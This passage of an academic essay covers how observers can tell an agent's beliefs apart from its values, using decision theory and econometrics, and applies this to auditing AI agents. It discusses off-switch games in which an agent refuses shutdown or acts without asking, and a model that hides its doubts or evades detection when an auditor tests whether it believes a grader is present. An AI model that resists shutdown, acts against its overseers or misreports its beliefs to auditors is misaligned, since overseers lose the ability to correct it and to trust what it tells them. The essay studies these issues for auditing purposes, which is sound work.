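An auditor also can't assume that an agent that refuses to defer has no doubts. The agent may think that the human would choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. The agent may also have another way to resolve its doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems' incentives to resist human override, concludes that deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and where else it can get the information.

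The agent may also know something that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant that wants to delete some files for a user. Its code is written for either the old or the new version of her operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version she has, but neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations are equally likely.

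| Value of running the code | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to approve if she has the new version and refuse if she has the old one, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running code for the old version without asking, and asking only about code for the new version. So an assistant that fully shares the user's aims, but doesn't know which version she has, does best by acting without asking her half the time.

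The opposite inference, from deference to doubt, is safer but still needs an assumption about why the agent defers. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the off-switch game to an agent that repeatedly chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight. The agent learns to ask because asking has earned it reward, so it need not be unsure about what the human wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent may prefer not to disobey people because it cares about respecting their preferences. Such an agent could accept shutdown even if it were certain that this was a mistake.

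Designers have their own reason not to rely on doubt alone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a reply to the off-switch paper, argues that a shutdown button should still work if somebody specified the system's prior wrongly. For an auditor, this means that an agent may have plenty of doubt and still refuse to defer, if its doubt is spread over the wrong possibilities.

### Bets that nobody can settle

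Selling information about V, deferring to someone who knows whether V is right, and betting on V all require someone to establish whether V is right. That is possible when V is a factual claim, such as that a grader is present, but much harder when V is a moral claim.

Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, imagines a bookie who offers a bet on whether act utilitarianism is true. The offer would puzzle even someone quite confident that the theory is false. Ridge also reports the philosopher James Dreier's remark that nobody can really explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. It is similarly unclear what it would mean to prefer $500 for certain to a gamble that pays $1,000 if lying is wrong and $100 if it isn't.

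An observer could appoint a judge, but the agent would then be betting on the judge's verdict. Suppose a panel of philosophers will decide, and A and B both think it has an 80% chance of being right whichever value is right. A ticket that pays one neutral unit if the panel chooses V is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 to A and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 to B. If they think the panel is no better than a coin toss, the ticket is worth 0.5 to both. So the observer also needs to know how reliable the agent thinks the panel is. If the agent expects that nobody will ever settle the bet, the ticket is worth nothing to it, whatever its credence in V.

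Economists and computer scientists have tried to pay for honest predictions without checking the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which participants predict one after another, and the market may close at random after each prediction. Nearly all participants are then paid according to how close their prediction was to the last one. The last participant has the most information, having seen all the earlier predictions.

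*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is sceptical of the simpler idea of running an ordinary prediction market and settling it at its own final price. Researchers once did this with a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, because the replications were taking too long, and the market turned out to be right about 75% of them. But the traders had expected real results to settle the market, so this isn't evidence that such markets work when traders know no result is coming. The review compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it gives its prices any value.

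Srinivasan and colleagues' design doesn't solve the auditor's problem, even if it works well on people, because it still has to reward the agent with something. An agent that holds some of V's good, or expects to, also has a stake in V that can distort its answers. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows this for lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes.

Ridge's own solution is to ask how a person would act if she believed that something she cared about depended on whether the moral claim was true. When someone who believes in karma or punishment after death tells a lie, she is in effect betting that lying is not wrong. For an atheist, the thing she cares about might be doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Ridge admits that giving a person such a belief could change the credence the test was meant to measure.

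The atheist's version also works only if doing right matters equally whichever claim is true. This holds for A, whose weights are both 9. For B, doing right matters 81 times as much if V is true as if U is true. An observer who assumed equal importance would wrongly infer from B's effective weights of 8.1 and 0.9 that B has a credence of 0.9 in V.

### The general rule

All of these tests give the agent a signal and let it act on what it learns. The signal can be an argument, a purchased answer, the human's hand on the off switch or a panel's verdict. Let ℓ(e | s) be the probability of signal e if s is the true state, and let f(s, e) be what the agent gets under a plan f if the state is s and the signal is e. The plan's expected utility is

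Σₛ p(s) · Σₑ ℓ(e | s) · uₛ(f(s, e)).

Rescaling replaces p(s) with q(s) and multiplies uₛ by p(s)/q(s). This factor depends only on the state, so it comes outside the inner sum and q(s) cancels as before. Every plan keeps the same expected utility, so no signal can distinguish an agent from its rescaled version.

| Test | A | B′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of U's good worth one of V's, after the signal against V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
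| Neutral units worth one of V's good, after the signal against V | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Price of information: V's good or nine units of U's | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Price of information: V's good or 8.1 neutral units | 0.81 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Incentive to defer: action destroys one unit of U's good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Incentive to defer: action uses up five neutral units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ticket for one neutral unit if V is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

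B gives different results from A only when the neutral good is used as one of the options or as the payoff, and B′ always gives the same results as A. So a test can separate credence from weight only by using a good that somebody assumes to be neutral, or data beyond choices. This holds for agents that maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and cannot influence which value is right. Tsakas likewise observes that the solutions economists have proposed rely on data that go well beyond choices among acts.

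An agent's own forecasts are one example of such data. If the human knows which value is right, and the action serves only V and has some drawback, A expects her to stop the action 10% of the time, while B and B′ expect her to stop it 90% of the time. An auditor who could get an honest forecast would learn the agent's credence, but asking for a forecast differs from observing a choice, and rewarding accuracy would again raise the question of what reward to use.

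One reply to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* looks like a counterexample. In it, the founder swaps a 10% chance of $9 billion for a 90% chance of $1 billion. The news that doubles her odds of success raises her true chance to 2/11, so the company is worth 2/11 × $9 billion, or about $1.64 billion. With a prize of $1 billion, she would need a probability of 164% to get that figure. According to the reply, someone who swaps probabilities and utilities can no longer use evidence in the same way.

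But the founder has rescaled only the prize. If she multiplies her credence in success by nine, she must divide the value of *every* dollar she would have after success by nine, including dollars unrelated to the company. Her credence in failure falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so she must multiply the value of every dollar after failure by nine. The news then raises her inflated credence in success from 0.9 to 18/19. On her new scale, the company is worth 18/19 of a billion, and a dollar for certain is worth 18/19 × 1/9 + 1/19 × 9 = 11/19. Dividing the first by the second gives 18/11 billion, again $1.64 billion. The reply reached an impossible probability only because it treated a dollar for certain as worth the same whether the company succeeds or fails.

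Such a founder isn't very far-fetched. According to another reply, money beyond the first $10 million or so is just points on a scoreboard. In that case, an extra dollar would be worth much more to her if the company failed than if it made her a billionaire.

A third reply, more pessimistic than the rule, is that any posterior (the credences someone has after seeing the evidence) is consistent with any evidence, given a strange enough prior, so an observer needs strong assumptions or extra information to make sense of an agent. An observer may indeed not know how strongly an agent takes a piece of evidence. If B treated the signal against V as only about 1.9 times as likely under U as under V, it would give up at most 4.5 neutral units for a unit of V's good, just like A. But trades between the two values would reveal this, because B would then value a unit of V's good at about 4.8 units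 of U's, while A would value it at one. As long as the evidence doesn't change the weights, these trades show how far it moved the agent's odds, but not where the odds started.

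## How economic theory recovers beliefs when stakes differ

The paralysed man's wife might have a credence of 0.90, 0.50 or 0.10 in his recovery and still make the same decision about insurance. Economists have proposed several ways to find out which credence she has. Most add something to ordinary choices, such as bets on a further event or answers to hypothetical questions. They all need an assumption that the choices cannot confirm, but some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

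### A proxy in which the agent has no stake

Tsakas adds a second uncertain event, which he calls a *proxy*. The agent must not care how the proxy turns out once she knows the answer to the original question. In his main example, the husband takes part in a trial of a new drug. A random draw gives him an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which he got. She cares a great deal about whether he recovers or stays paralysed, but once she knows which, it makes no difference to her whether he had the drug.

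An observer can therefore offer her bets on whether he had the drug, with payment only if he recovers. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if he recovers and had the drug, and another pays $80 if he recovers, whatever he was given. Both pay only if he recovers, so a dollar from either ticket is worth the same to her, however much that is. If she is risk-neutral and indifferent between the tickets, she thinks that, given that he recovers, the probability that he had the drug is 0.80. Suppose similar tickets that pay only if he stays paralysed show that she puts the probability at 0.40 in that case.

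Let x be her credence that he will recover, now that he is in the trial. Her overall credence that he had the drug is then 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x). She knows that the draw was fair, so this must equal 0.50, and x must be 0.25. That gives her credence in each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo leaves his chances as they were before the trial, so her original credence in his recovery was 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. Her decision about insurance then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

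This is consistent with the rule that no signal can distinguish an agent from its rescaled version. A woman with a credence of 0.90 who valued money equally in both cases could make all the same bets, including the bets on the drug, but only if she believed that her husband had a 79% chance of receiving it. The observer rules her out by assuming that the wife accepts the announced 50% chance.

The method also requires that the wife have no stake in the proxy once she knows whether he has recovered. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original credence unchanged. She must also think that the drug affects recovery, because if she gave recovery the same probability with the drug as with the placebo, every value of x would fit. Tsakas shows that choices can test only this last condition, and only if the observer already accepts that she has no stake in the proxy. Choices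 can sometimes rule out an event as a proxy, but they can never prove that it is suitable.

Small failures of these conditions can cause large errors in the observer's estimate. Suppose the wife suspects that the doctors favoured her husband and gave him a 60% chance of the drug. If she made the same bets, her original credence would be 0.25, but the observer would still calculate 0.10. Or suppose the drug has side effects that are expensive to treat, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers on the drug as when he recovers on the placebo. She would then bet as if the probability of 0.80 were 0.89, and the observer would put her original credence below 0.05.

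Tsakas argues in defence that an observer can choose the proxy. He compares this with instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable they have picked. Someone who worries about the placebo effect could instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects nothing but recovery. The wife has never known whether her husband has the gene, so her original credence would be x itself. The same answers would then imply a credence of 0.25.

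An observer can also build a proxy. Suppose the wife learns that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that the doctor is either an expert or a charlatan. If she thinks recovery unlikely, the prediction will make her suspect a charlatan, so the observer has to set the odds after she has heard it. Tsakas does this with an urn. It holds a green ball for each expert who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who predicts paralysis, plus some blank balls, half green and half red, that represent nobody's opinion. The observer draws a ball, and tells the wife its colour and what share of the balls of that colour are genuine. Whether the ball is genuine is the proxy. She can have any view about how accurate the experts are, as long as she thinks that their predictions carry some information. (It would be wise not to tell her how many blank balls there are. She could then work out from the announced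 share how many experts had predicted recovery, which would change the credence that the observer is trying to measure.)

### Counting choices under different information

Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) recovers an agent's beliefs from how often it makes each choice across many similar cases. Before each choice, the agent receives a signal, which the observer need not see. According to *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Lu, the method assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that signals change its beliefs but not its tastes.

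Suppose V is a claim that is right in some cases and wrong in others, such as that a grader is present. For each new case, agent A has a credence of 0.9 in V and agent B′ has a credence of 0.1. Each then receives a signal that is favourable to V with probability 0.9 if V is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The two agents react in the same way. Both value one unit of V's good at nine units of U's before the signal, 81 after a favourable signal, and one after an unfavourable signal.

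But A expects a favourable signal in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and B′ in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The observer can find the actual rate of favourable signals by repeatedly offering 20 units of U's good for one unit of V's, which either agent will refuse only after a favourable signal. If the agent refuses 82% of the time and its expectations are right, its credence p in V satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82, so p is 0.9 and the agent is A.

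This calculation uses the known reliability of the signals. Lu shows that an observer who does not know their reliability can instead use choices under two information treatments, as long as one is strictly more informative than the other. The less informative treatment can consist of giving the agent no signal. This helps because a Bayesian agent's credence before a signal equals the average of its possible credences afterwards, weighted by how often it expects each signal.

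If V and U have equal weights, as they do for A, the prices of 81 and one after the signal imply credences in V of 81/82 and 1/2. The signal is favourable in 82% of cases, so these credences average 0.82 × 81/82 + 0.18 × 1/2 = 0.90, which matches the credence implied by the price of nine before the signal. If V's weight is 81 times U's, as it is for B′, the same two prices imply credences of 1/2 and 1/82, which average about 0.41. But the price of nine then implies a credence of 0.10, so these weights do not fit the data.

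The weakness is that the rate of favourable signals depends on how often V is right, not on what the agent believes. Suppose V is right in 90% of cases, but the agent is B′ and wrongly thinks V is right in only 10%. It will still receive favourable signals 82% of the time and react to them exactly as A would, so the observer will conclude that its credence is 0.9.

So the agent's expectations about the signals have to match their real frequencies. Lu (2016) also describes a *calibrated* version of the model, in which the agent's beliefs match the observed frequency of states, and gives conditions on choices under which it holds. These conditions would not detect B′ in the example, because B′ makes the same choices as a well-calibrated A.

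Lu applies the method to bias in hiring, lending and medical advice. An employer who turns down one group of applicants more often may think they are less able, or may simply not want to hire them. Experienced employers see many applicants, so they may have a fair idea of how their signals are distributed. Tsakas points out that the method does not apply to questions that arise only once, such as whether the husband will recover or who will win the next presidential election.

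### Agents that can influence the outcome

Bets normally concern events that the agent cannot affect. If an archer can win $100 for missing a target, he may miss on purpose. Economists call this *moral hazard* and usually treat it as a nuisance, but Jacques Drèze realised in 1961 that it can also help identify beliefs.

Rescaling multiplies the agent's credence in each state by some factor. If the agent has only one set of credences, many combinations of factors will keep their sum at 1. An agent that can influence the outcome has a different set of credences for each action it might take, and the same factors have to work for all of them. Suppose one action gives V a 20% chance of being right and another gives it a 60% chance. If we multiply the credences in V by a and those in U by b, we need

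0.2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no rescaling is possible. (This assumes that the utility of an outcome in a given state does not also depend on the action.)

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini later wrote that the method works if and only if the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this belief is not enough. His counterexample has three states, two of which are always equally likely. For example, suppose an agent controls the chance that someone tosses a fair coin. She can change the probability of all three states (heads, tails and no toss), but she cannot make heads more likely than tails. Her bets would fit equally well with her thinking that the coin lands heads only a quarter of the time and valuing every outcome three times as much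 after heads as after tails. Ruling out all such alternatives requires her to have as many independent sets of probabilities available as there are states.

Baccelli also argues that even a successful test would reveal the credences that the agent associates with each of her actions, which are not what observers want. Someone who wants to use her opinion of an event in his own decisions needs to know how likely she thinks it is apart from her own influence. It is not clear how he could work that out, particularly if he cannot see what she does. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) obtains a unique prior from a richer set of choices, in which the agent plans an action and a bet for each piece of information she might receive. Baccelli notes that this approach treats the actions as observable.

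Neither version helps with events the agent cannot control. Mr. Smith cannot affect his wife's operation, and Drèze and Rustichini acknowledged that their approach is no use for events like the weather.

### Hypothetical questions with stated probabilities

An observer could also ask the wife what she would prefer if the chance of recovery were some stated figure. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) uses hypothetical preferences of this kind and requires them to be consistent with the agent's actual preferences.

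For example, the observer could ask, "Suppose your husband had exactly a 50% chance of recovering. Would you rather have $1,000 if he recovers or $81,000 if he doesn't?" If she is indifferent and risk-neutral, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Combined with her insurance decision, this again implies a credence of 0.10. Similar questions would separate A from B′. If both supposed that V had a 50% chance of being right, A would exchange one neutral unit received if V is right for one received if U is right, while B′ would want 81 units in return.

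However, the observer must trust that the wife really used the stated 50%. Rescaling applies to hypothetical choices under one set of probabilities just as it does to real ones. Baccelli reports that preferences under a single stated set of probabilities do not uniquely identify beliefs.

A later version by Karni and Schmeidler adds comparisons between different stated probabilities. Mr. Smith might have to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", with each outcome certain. Such answers put the utilities of outcomes in different states on one scale. The observer can then divide these utilities out of the products that Mr. Smith's real choices reveal, which leaves his credence. But nobody could offer him this choice, because his wife's survival and her death would both have to be certain. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible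 choices".

Verbal reports do help with the husband who would pay nothing for a ticket that paid out only if his wife died. If he says he would still prefer more money to less then, the observer can conclude that he assigns her death zero probability. If he says money would mean nothing to him then, the observer knows why he refuses the ticket but still cannot tell how likely he thinks her death is.

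### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case". In his example, a woman buying health insurance has no idea how likely she is to be injured, and she judges each contract by its worst outcome. She will buy cover until she would be equally well off injured or healthy. If she buys c dollars of cover at a premium of π per dollar, her purchase shows that her wealth plus c gives her the same utility when injured as her wealth minus πc does when healthy. An expected utility maximiser's choices never reveal such a comparison between states.

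The same thing happens with less extreme caution. Suppose an agent says only that its credence in V is between 0.3 and 0.7, and it values every bundle of goods at the lowest expected utility in that range. V has a weight of 9 and U a weight of 1.

- If the agent has fewer than nine units of U's good for each unit of V's, its worst case is that V is unlikely. It uses a credence of 0.3 and values a unit of V's good at (0.3 × 9)/0.7 ≈ 3.9 units of U's.
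- If it has more than nine units of U's good for each unit of V's, its worst case is that V is likely. It uses 0.7 and values a unit of V's good at (0.7 × 9)/0.3 = 21 units of U's.

If the price jumps when the agent holds nine units of U's good for each unit of V's, an observer can infer that the weights are in the ratio 9 to 1. Dividing the two prices by nine gives odds of 3:7 and 7:3, which are the ends of the agent's range of credences. These trades need no neutral good, and nobody has to find out whether V is right.

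Mononen proves that this kind of identification is possible for a wide class of cautious and incautious agents if they have what he calls full-dimensional uncertainty. Roughly, this means the agent is unsure about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to it. Baccelli gives a similar result and explains the connection with moral hazard. Like the archer, such an agent applies different probabilities to different acts, even though it has no influence over the outcome, so rescaling would have to work for all these probabilities at once.

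This may be of limited practical use. If the agent's credences ranged from 0.49 to 0.51, the two prices would be about 8.6 and 9.4, and an observer would need very precise data to notice the jump. The range may also reflect caution as well as belief, since an agent might use a wide range either because it has little evidence or because it dislikes uncertainty. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) proposes a model that separates imprecise beliefs from tastes, even when the tastes are also imprecise and vary with the state.

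Baccelli describes his result as only limited good news. It assumes that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. It also does not help recover the beliefs of agents that maximise expected utility, as many theorists think rational agents should.

### Can choices be enough?

In 2017 Baccelli argued that any solution that works for all the ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death must use preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the agent has no influence over the events in question. Lu's and Tsakas's methods seem to be counterexamples, because both use only choices as data.

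But both methods need assumptions as well as choices. Lu's observer must assume that the agent's expectations match the frequencies of the signals, and Tsakas's must assume that the agent has no stake in the proxy and accepts the announced odds. Savage also needed an extra assumption to get a unique probability from choices. If his approach does not count as a solution, it is hard to see why the newer methods should, and Baccelli's claim still holds for agents that maximise expected utility.

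But the assumption that the wife does not care whether her recovered husband had the drug is much easier to believe than the assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not he can walk. Relying on the first instead of the second is therefore an improvement for anyone who wants a good estimate of her credence, even if it is not a solution in Baccelli's sense.

The proxy method also fails for one of the husbands Baccelli describes. If nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, he would not care about a bet that paid only if she died. An observer could not measure his beliefs about the proxy given that she dies, and so could not solve for his credence that she will survive. Tsakas's main result assumes that the agent cares about something in every state.

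### Trying the methods on an AI

An auditor could apply Lu's method to a factual claim, such as that a grader is present, by running a model on thousands of tasks, some graded and some not, with hints of varying reliability as the signals. However, the method misreads models that are wrong about how often they are graded, and these are probably the models the auditor would most like to detect. The method is even less suitable for a moral claim, because a moral claim is not true in some cases and false in others, so there is no frequency for the model's credence to match.

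Drèze's approach has a similar limit, because it only works for claims whose truth the agent can affect. A model might be able to affect whether anyone checks its work, for instance by producing something suspicious, but it can't make a moral claim true.

Mononen's result is more promising for moral claims, because an auditor could offer a model trades between goods that serve different values without having to settle which value is right. This would work only if the model treated its moral uncertainty as a range and was cautious or optimistic about it. The auditor would also have to rule out a simpler reason for a change in the rate at which the model trades them: each extra unit of a good may be worth less to the model than the last.

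The proxy method needs less from the model. Suppose an auditor adapts the urn to V, using verdicts from experts mixed with blank ones. The auditor draws a verdict, which favours V, and tells the model that half of the verdicts favouring V are genuine. Both A and B′ think that an expert is nine times as likely to favour V if V is right as if U is right. They would give the following answers about the verdict:

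| | Agent A | Agent B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the verdict is genuine, if V is right | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Probability that the verdict is genuine, if U is right | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Announced probability that the verdict is genuine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original credence in V that these imply | 0.9 | 0.1 |

B′ initially doubted V. If V turns out to be right, B′ will take this as good evidence that the verdict came from a real expert. A expected V to be right anyway, so it learns much less about the verdict.

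If V is the claim that a grader is present, the experts could be detectors that look for signs of grading, and the auditor could use bets to obtain these answers. The payment would have to be worth something to the model in each case, but it need not be worth the same in both, so the auditor would no longer need a neutral good. The main worry is that the model might care about the proxy itself. For example, a model that wanted to avoid detection might care whether its developers had collected genuine reports.

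If V is a moral claim, the experts could be philosophers. The model might think they are no better than chance at judging V. It would then answer 0.50 to both questions, and the auditor would learn nothing. Even if the model trusted them, some bets would pay only if V was right and others only if U was right, and nobody could establish which to pay. The auditor could still ask the model to suppose that V is right and say how likely the verdict is to be genuine. But the answer would be a verbal report, not a choice, and a capable model that wanted to hide its doubts about V could work out that it should answer 0.52 and 0.11.

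## Beliefs and tastes in econometric data

Economists who study real decisions can seldom add an urn or a side bet. They have records of what doctors prescribed and whom employers hired, and they want to know how much those decisions depended on beliefs and how much on preferences.

### Decisions with a threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory result arrives. Let p be her credence that the patient has a bacterial infection, M the cost of missing an infection, and F the cost of a false alarm, here a needless prescription. She prescribes if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which is the same as

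[p / (1 − p)] · [M / F] > 1.

The first factor is the odds of infection, and the second is how bad she thinks a miss is relative to a false alarm. If she thinks a miss is four times as bad, she prescribes whenever she puts the odds above 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

Suppose she overstates the odds by a factor of k. She then prescribes when k · (true odds) · (M/F) is greater than 1, exactly like a doctor who judges the odds correctly and has a cost ratio k times as large. For example, a doctor who overstates the odds threefold and has a cost ratio of 4 treats every patient whose true odds exceed 1 to 12. A doctor who judges the odds correctly and has a cost ratio of 12 does the same, so their prescriptions will match no matter how many patients they see.

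Sometimes the people who set a threshold explain it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) discusses recommendations on screening for colorectal cancer, which imply a higher threshold at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75, and a threshold of 1 (never screen) after 85. The stated reasons are that older people face more complications and are more likely to die of something else first. Without that explanation, someone who saw that screening stops after 85 might conclude that doctors think the cancer is rare in the very old.

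Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates an observer's skill at detecting a signal from her readiness to say there is one. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well her evidence distinguishes cases with a signal from cases without one. She says yes when the probability of her evidence given a signal, divided by its probability without one, exceeds her *criterion*. If she minimises expected loss, her criterion is the prior odds against a signal multiplied by F/M, where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed signal.

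Suppose the doctor treats 94% of infected patients and 33% of uninfected ones. If her evidence has the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, these rates imply a d′ of about 2 and a criterion of about 1/3. But the criterion depends on both how common she thinks infection is and how bad she considers a miss relative to a false alarm. If she thinks one patient in ten is infected, the prior odds against infection are 9, so she must regard a miss as 27 times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks half are infected, she must regard it as only three times as bad.

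*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) studies antibiotic prescribing using a model in which doctors can differ in both diagnostic skill and preferences. It notes that a well-known study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that all judges predict risk equally well and differ only in leniency. Allowing for skill is an improvement, but it does not explain why a doctor has a low criterion for prescribing. She may dread missing an infection, or she may think infections are common.

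*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which an observer can detect systematic mistakes in settings such as hiring, diagnosis and pretrial release. It helps to assume that the decision-maker minds a given error equally in different kinds of case. Suppose a judge releases older defendants up to a 20% risk of reoffending but younger ones only up to 10%. In odds, these limits are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9. If he minds a wrong release equally whatever the defendant's age, and likewise a wrong detention, he must be overstating younger defendants' odds by a factor of 2.25 relative to older defendants' odds. The observer still can't tell whether he is right about the older ones, because overstating everyone's odds would lead to the same decisions as a greater fear of crime.

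### Noise and the scale of utility

Real people don't apply thresholds perfectly, and a doctor may treat one of two patients who look identical in the records. A *discrete choice model* allows for this by adding random noise to the utility of each option. In the most common version, the logit model, the agent chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/σ),

where uᵢ is the option's utility and σ is the size of the noise. Utility appears only as a multiple of σ, so doubling every utility and the noise together changes nothing. If a commuter takes the train instead of the bus on 73% of days, the train's advantage is about one σ. She may have a mild preference that she follows fairly consistently, or a strong preference and very erratic habits.

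Economists usually set σ to 1 and measure utility in units of noise. They can still compare how much one person cares about different things. If an extra minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.05 units and an extra dollar spent lowers it by 0.25, a minute is worth 20 cents to her whatever σ is. But if both figures are half as large for her neighbour, he may care half as much about time and money, or his choices may be twice as noisy.

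If the choices of agents A and B′ are equally noisy, the two will choose each option equally often, because rescaling keeps the expected utility of every act the same. So although choice frequencies show how strongly an agent prefers an option, they can't distinguish A from B′ in this case.

Noise does help when an experimenter knows what the rewards are worth. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) re-examines experiments in which people made binary guesses for a known reward R. Without noise, a subject with credence p in answer A would choose A whenever p was above one half, and her choices would show little else about p. With noise, the log odds of her choosing A are R(2p − 1)/σ. The experimenter can find R/σ by including questions where the answer is almost certain. If the subject chooses A 95% of the time when A is almost certainly right, R/σ is about 2.9. If she then chooses A 75% of the time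 on a harder question, her credence in A is about 0.69. This assumes that she calculates the probability without error and that the reward is a neutral good, worth the same to her whichever answer is right.

### Choices that affect the future

An agent's patience can also be confused with its beliefs and tastes. Suppose someone would pay at most $20,000 for a training course that may bring her a $50,000 gain next year. Her credence that the course will pay off, multiplied by her *discount factor* (how much a dollar next year is worth to her now), must be 0.4. She could have a credence of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.8, or the reverse. If she also values the job it leads to for its own sake, even more combinations are possible.

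Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models for such decisions, partly to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated people's preferences under the high tax and then simulated other rates. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. (Machine learning researchers who infer rewards from behaviour use very similar mathematics.)

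John Rust proved in 1994 that observed choices do not identify these models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the present and future utility of one reference option before the choices determine the utilities of all the other options. Any other way of fixing them fits the same choices equally well but gives different utilities, even if it assumes that the agent ignores the future completely.

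In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) count the equations and unknowns in the infinite-horizon version. With J possible situations and K options, there are 2JK equations and 2JK + J + 1 unknowns. Ten situations and two options therefore give 40 equations and 51 unknowns. Setting the reference option's utility to zero in all ten situations removes ten unknowns, and fixing the discount factor removes one more, leaving 40.

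According to Hao and colleagues, most studies assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, although several that estimated it found lower values. Setting an option's utility to zero can also cause errors. Suppose the reference option is to close a factory, and firms that close can sell newer machines for more. A model that values closure at zero will misstate the profits from staying open and may mispredict how firms would respond to a subsidy. Some researchers avoid this assumption by using outside data on scrap values.

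An *exclusion restriction* can replace the assumed discount factor. The economist looks for two situations in which an option is equally attractive apart from its effect on the future. For example, suppose a course costs the same and is equally enjoyable in two towns, but graduates have an 80% chance of finding a job in one and a 40% chance in the other. If later choices show that a job is worth 5 units of noise, and the log odds of enrolling are 1.8 higher in the first town, the discount factor must be 1.8/(0.4 × 5) = 0.9. In models with more periods, such a restriction may leave several possible values for the discount factor. Hao and colleagues show that common assumptions about the shape of utility, such as that more of a good is always better, can narrow them down.

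The calculation also assumes that students know their chances. If they believed the chances were 90% and 10%, the same enrolment figures would imply a discount factor of 0.45. Magnac and Thesmar assume that agents know the true probabilities of each choice's outcomes, which they call "quite a strong assumption". A person who always makes the best choice never sees what the other options lead to, so she cannot learn the probabilities for those options from her own experience. She could learn them by watching others, but only if no hidden factor makes their prospects different from hers.

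Some newer models do not assume that beliefs are correct. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers agents that decide how much attention to pay before they choose. It shows that choices can in principle reveal an agent's beliefs, even mistaken ones, once the economist has identified its utilities and its cost of attention. But when the economist does not already know the beliefs, the study can identify only certain features of one of the utility functions, so the beliefs are hard to recover in practice.

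### Asking people what they expect

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of guessing what they believe. His first example is the choice of whether to go to college. One study assumed that each student expected the average income of earlier graduates in the same subject. Another assumed that students knew how income depended on ability, and a third that they judged colleges by admission test scores. These assumptions affect the conclusions. If students ignore their own ability when they form expectations, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the financial returns to college.

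His second example is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many economists have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski considers a selfish proposer, who maximises her own expected payoff, and a fair-minded one, who maximises the expected product of the two payoffs. Each may have one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If the sum is $12, they make these offers:

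| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | $3 | $6 |
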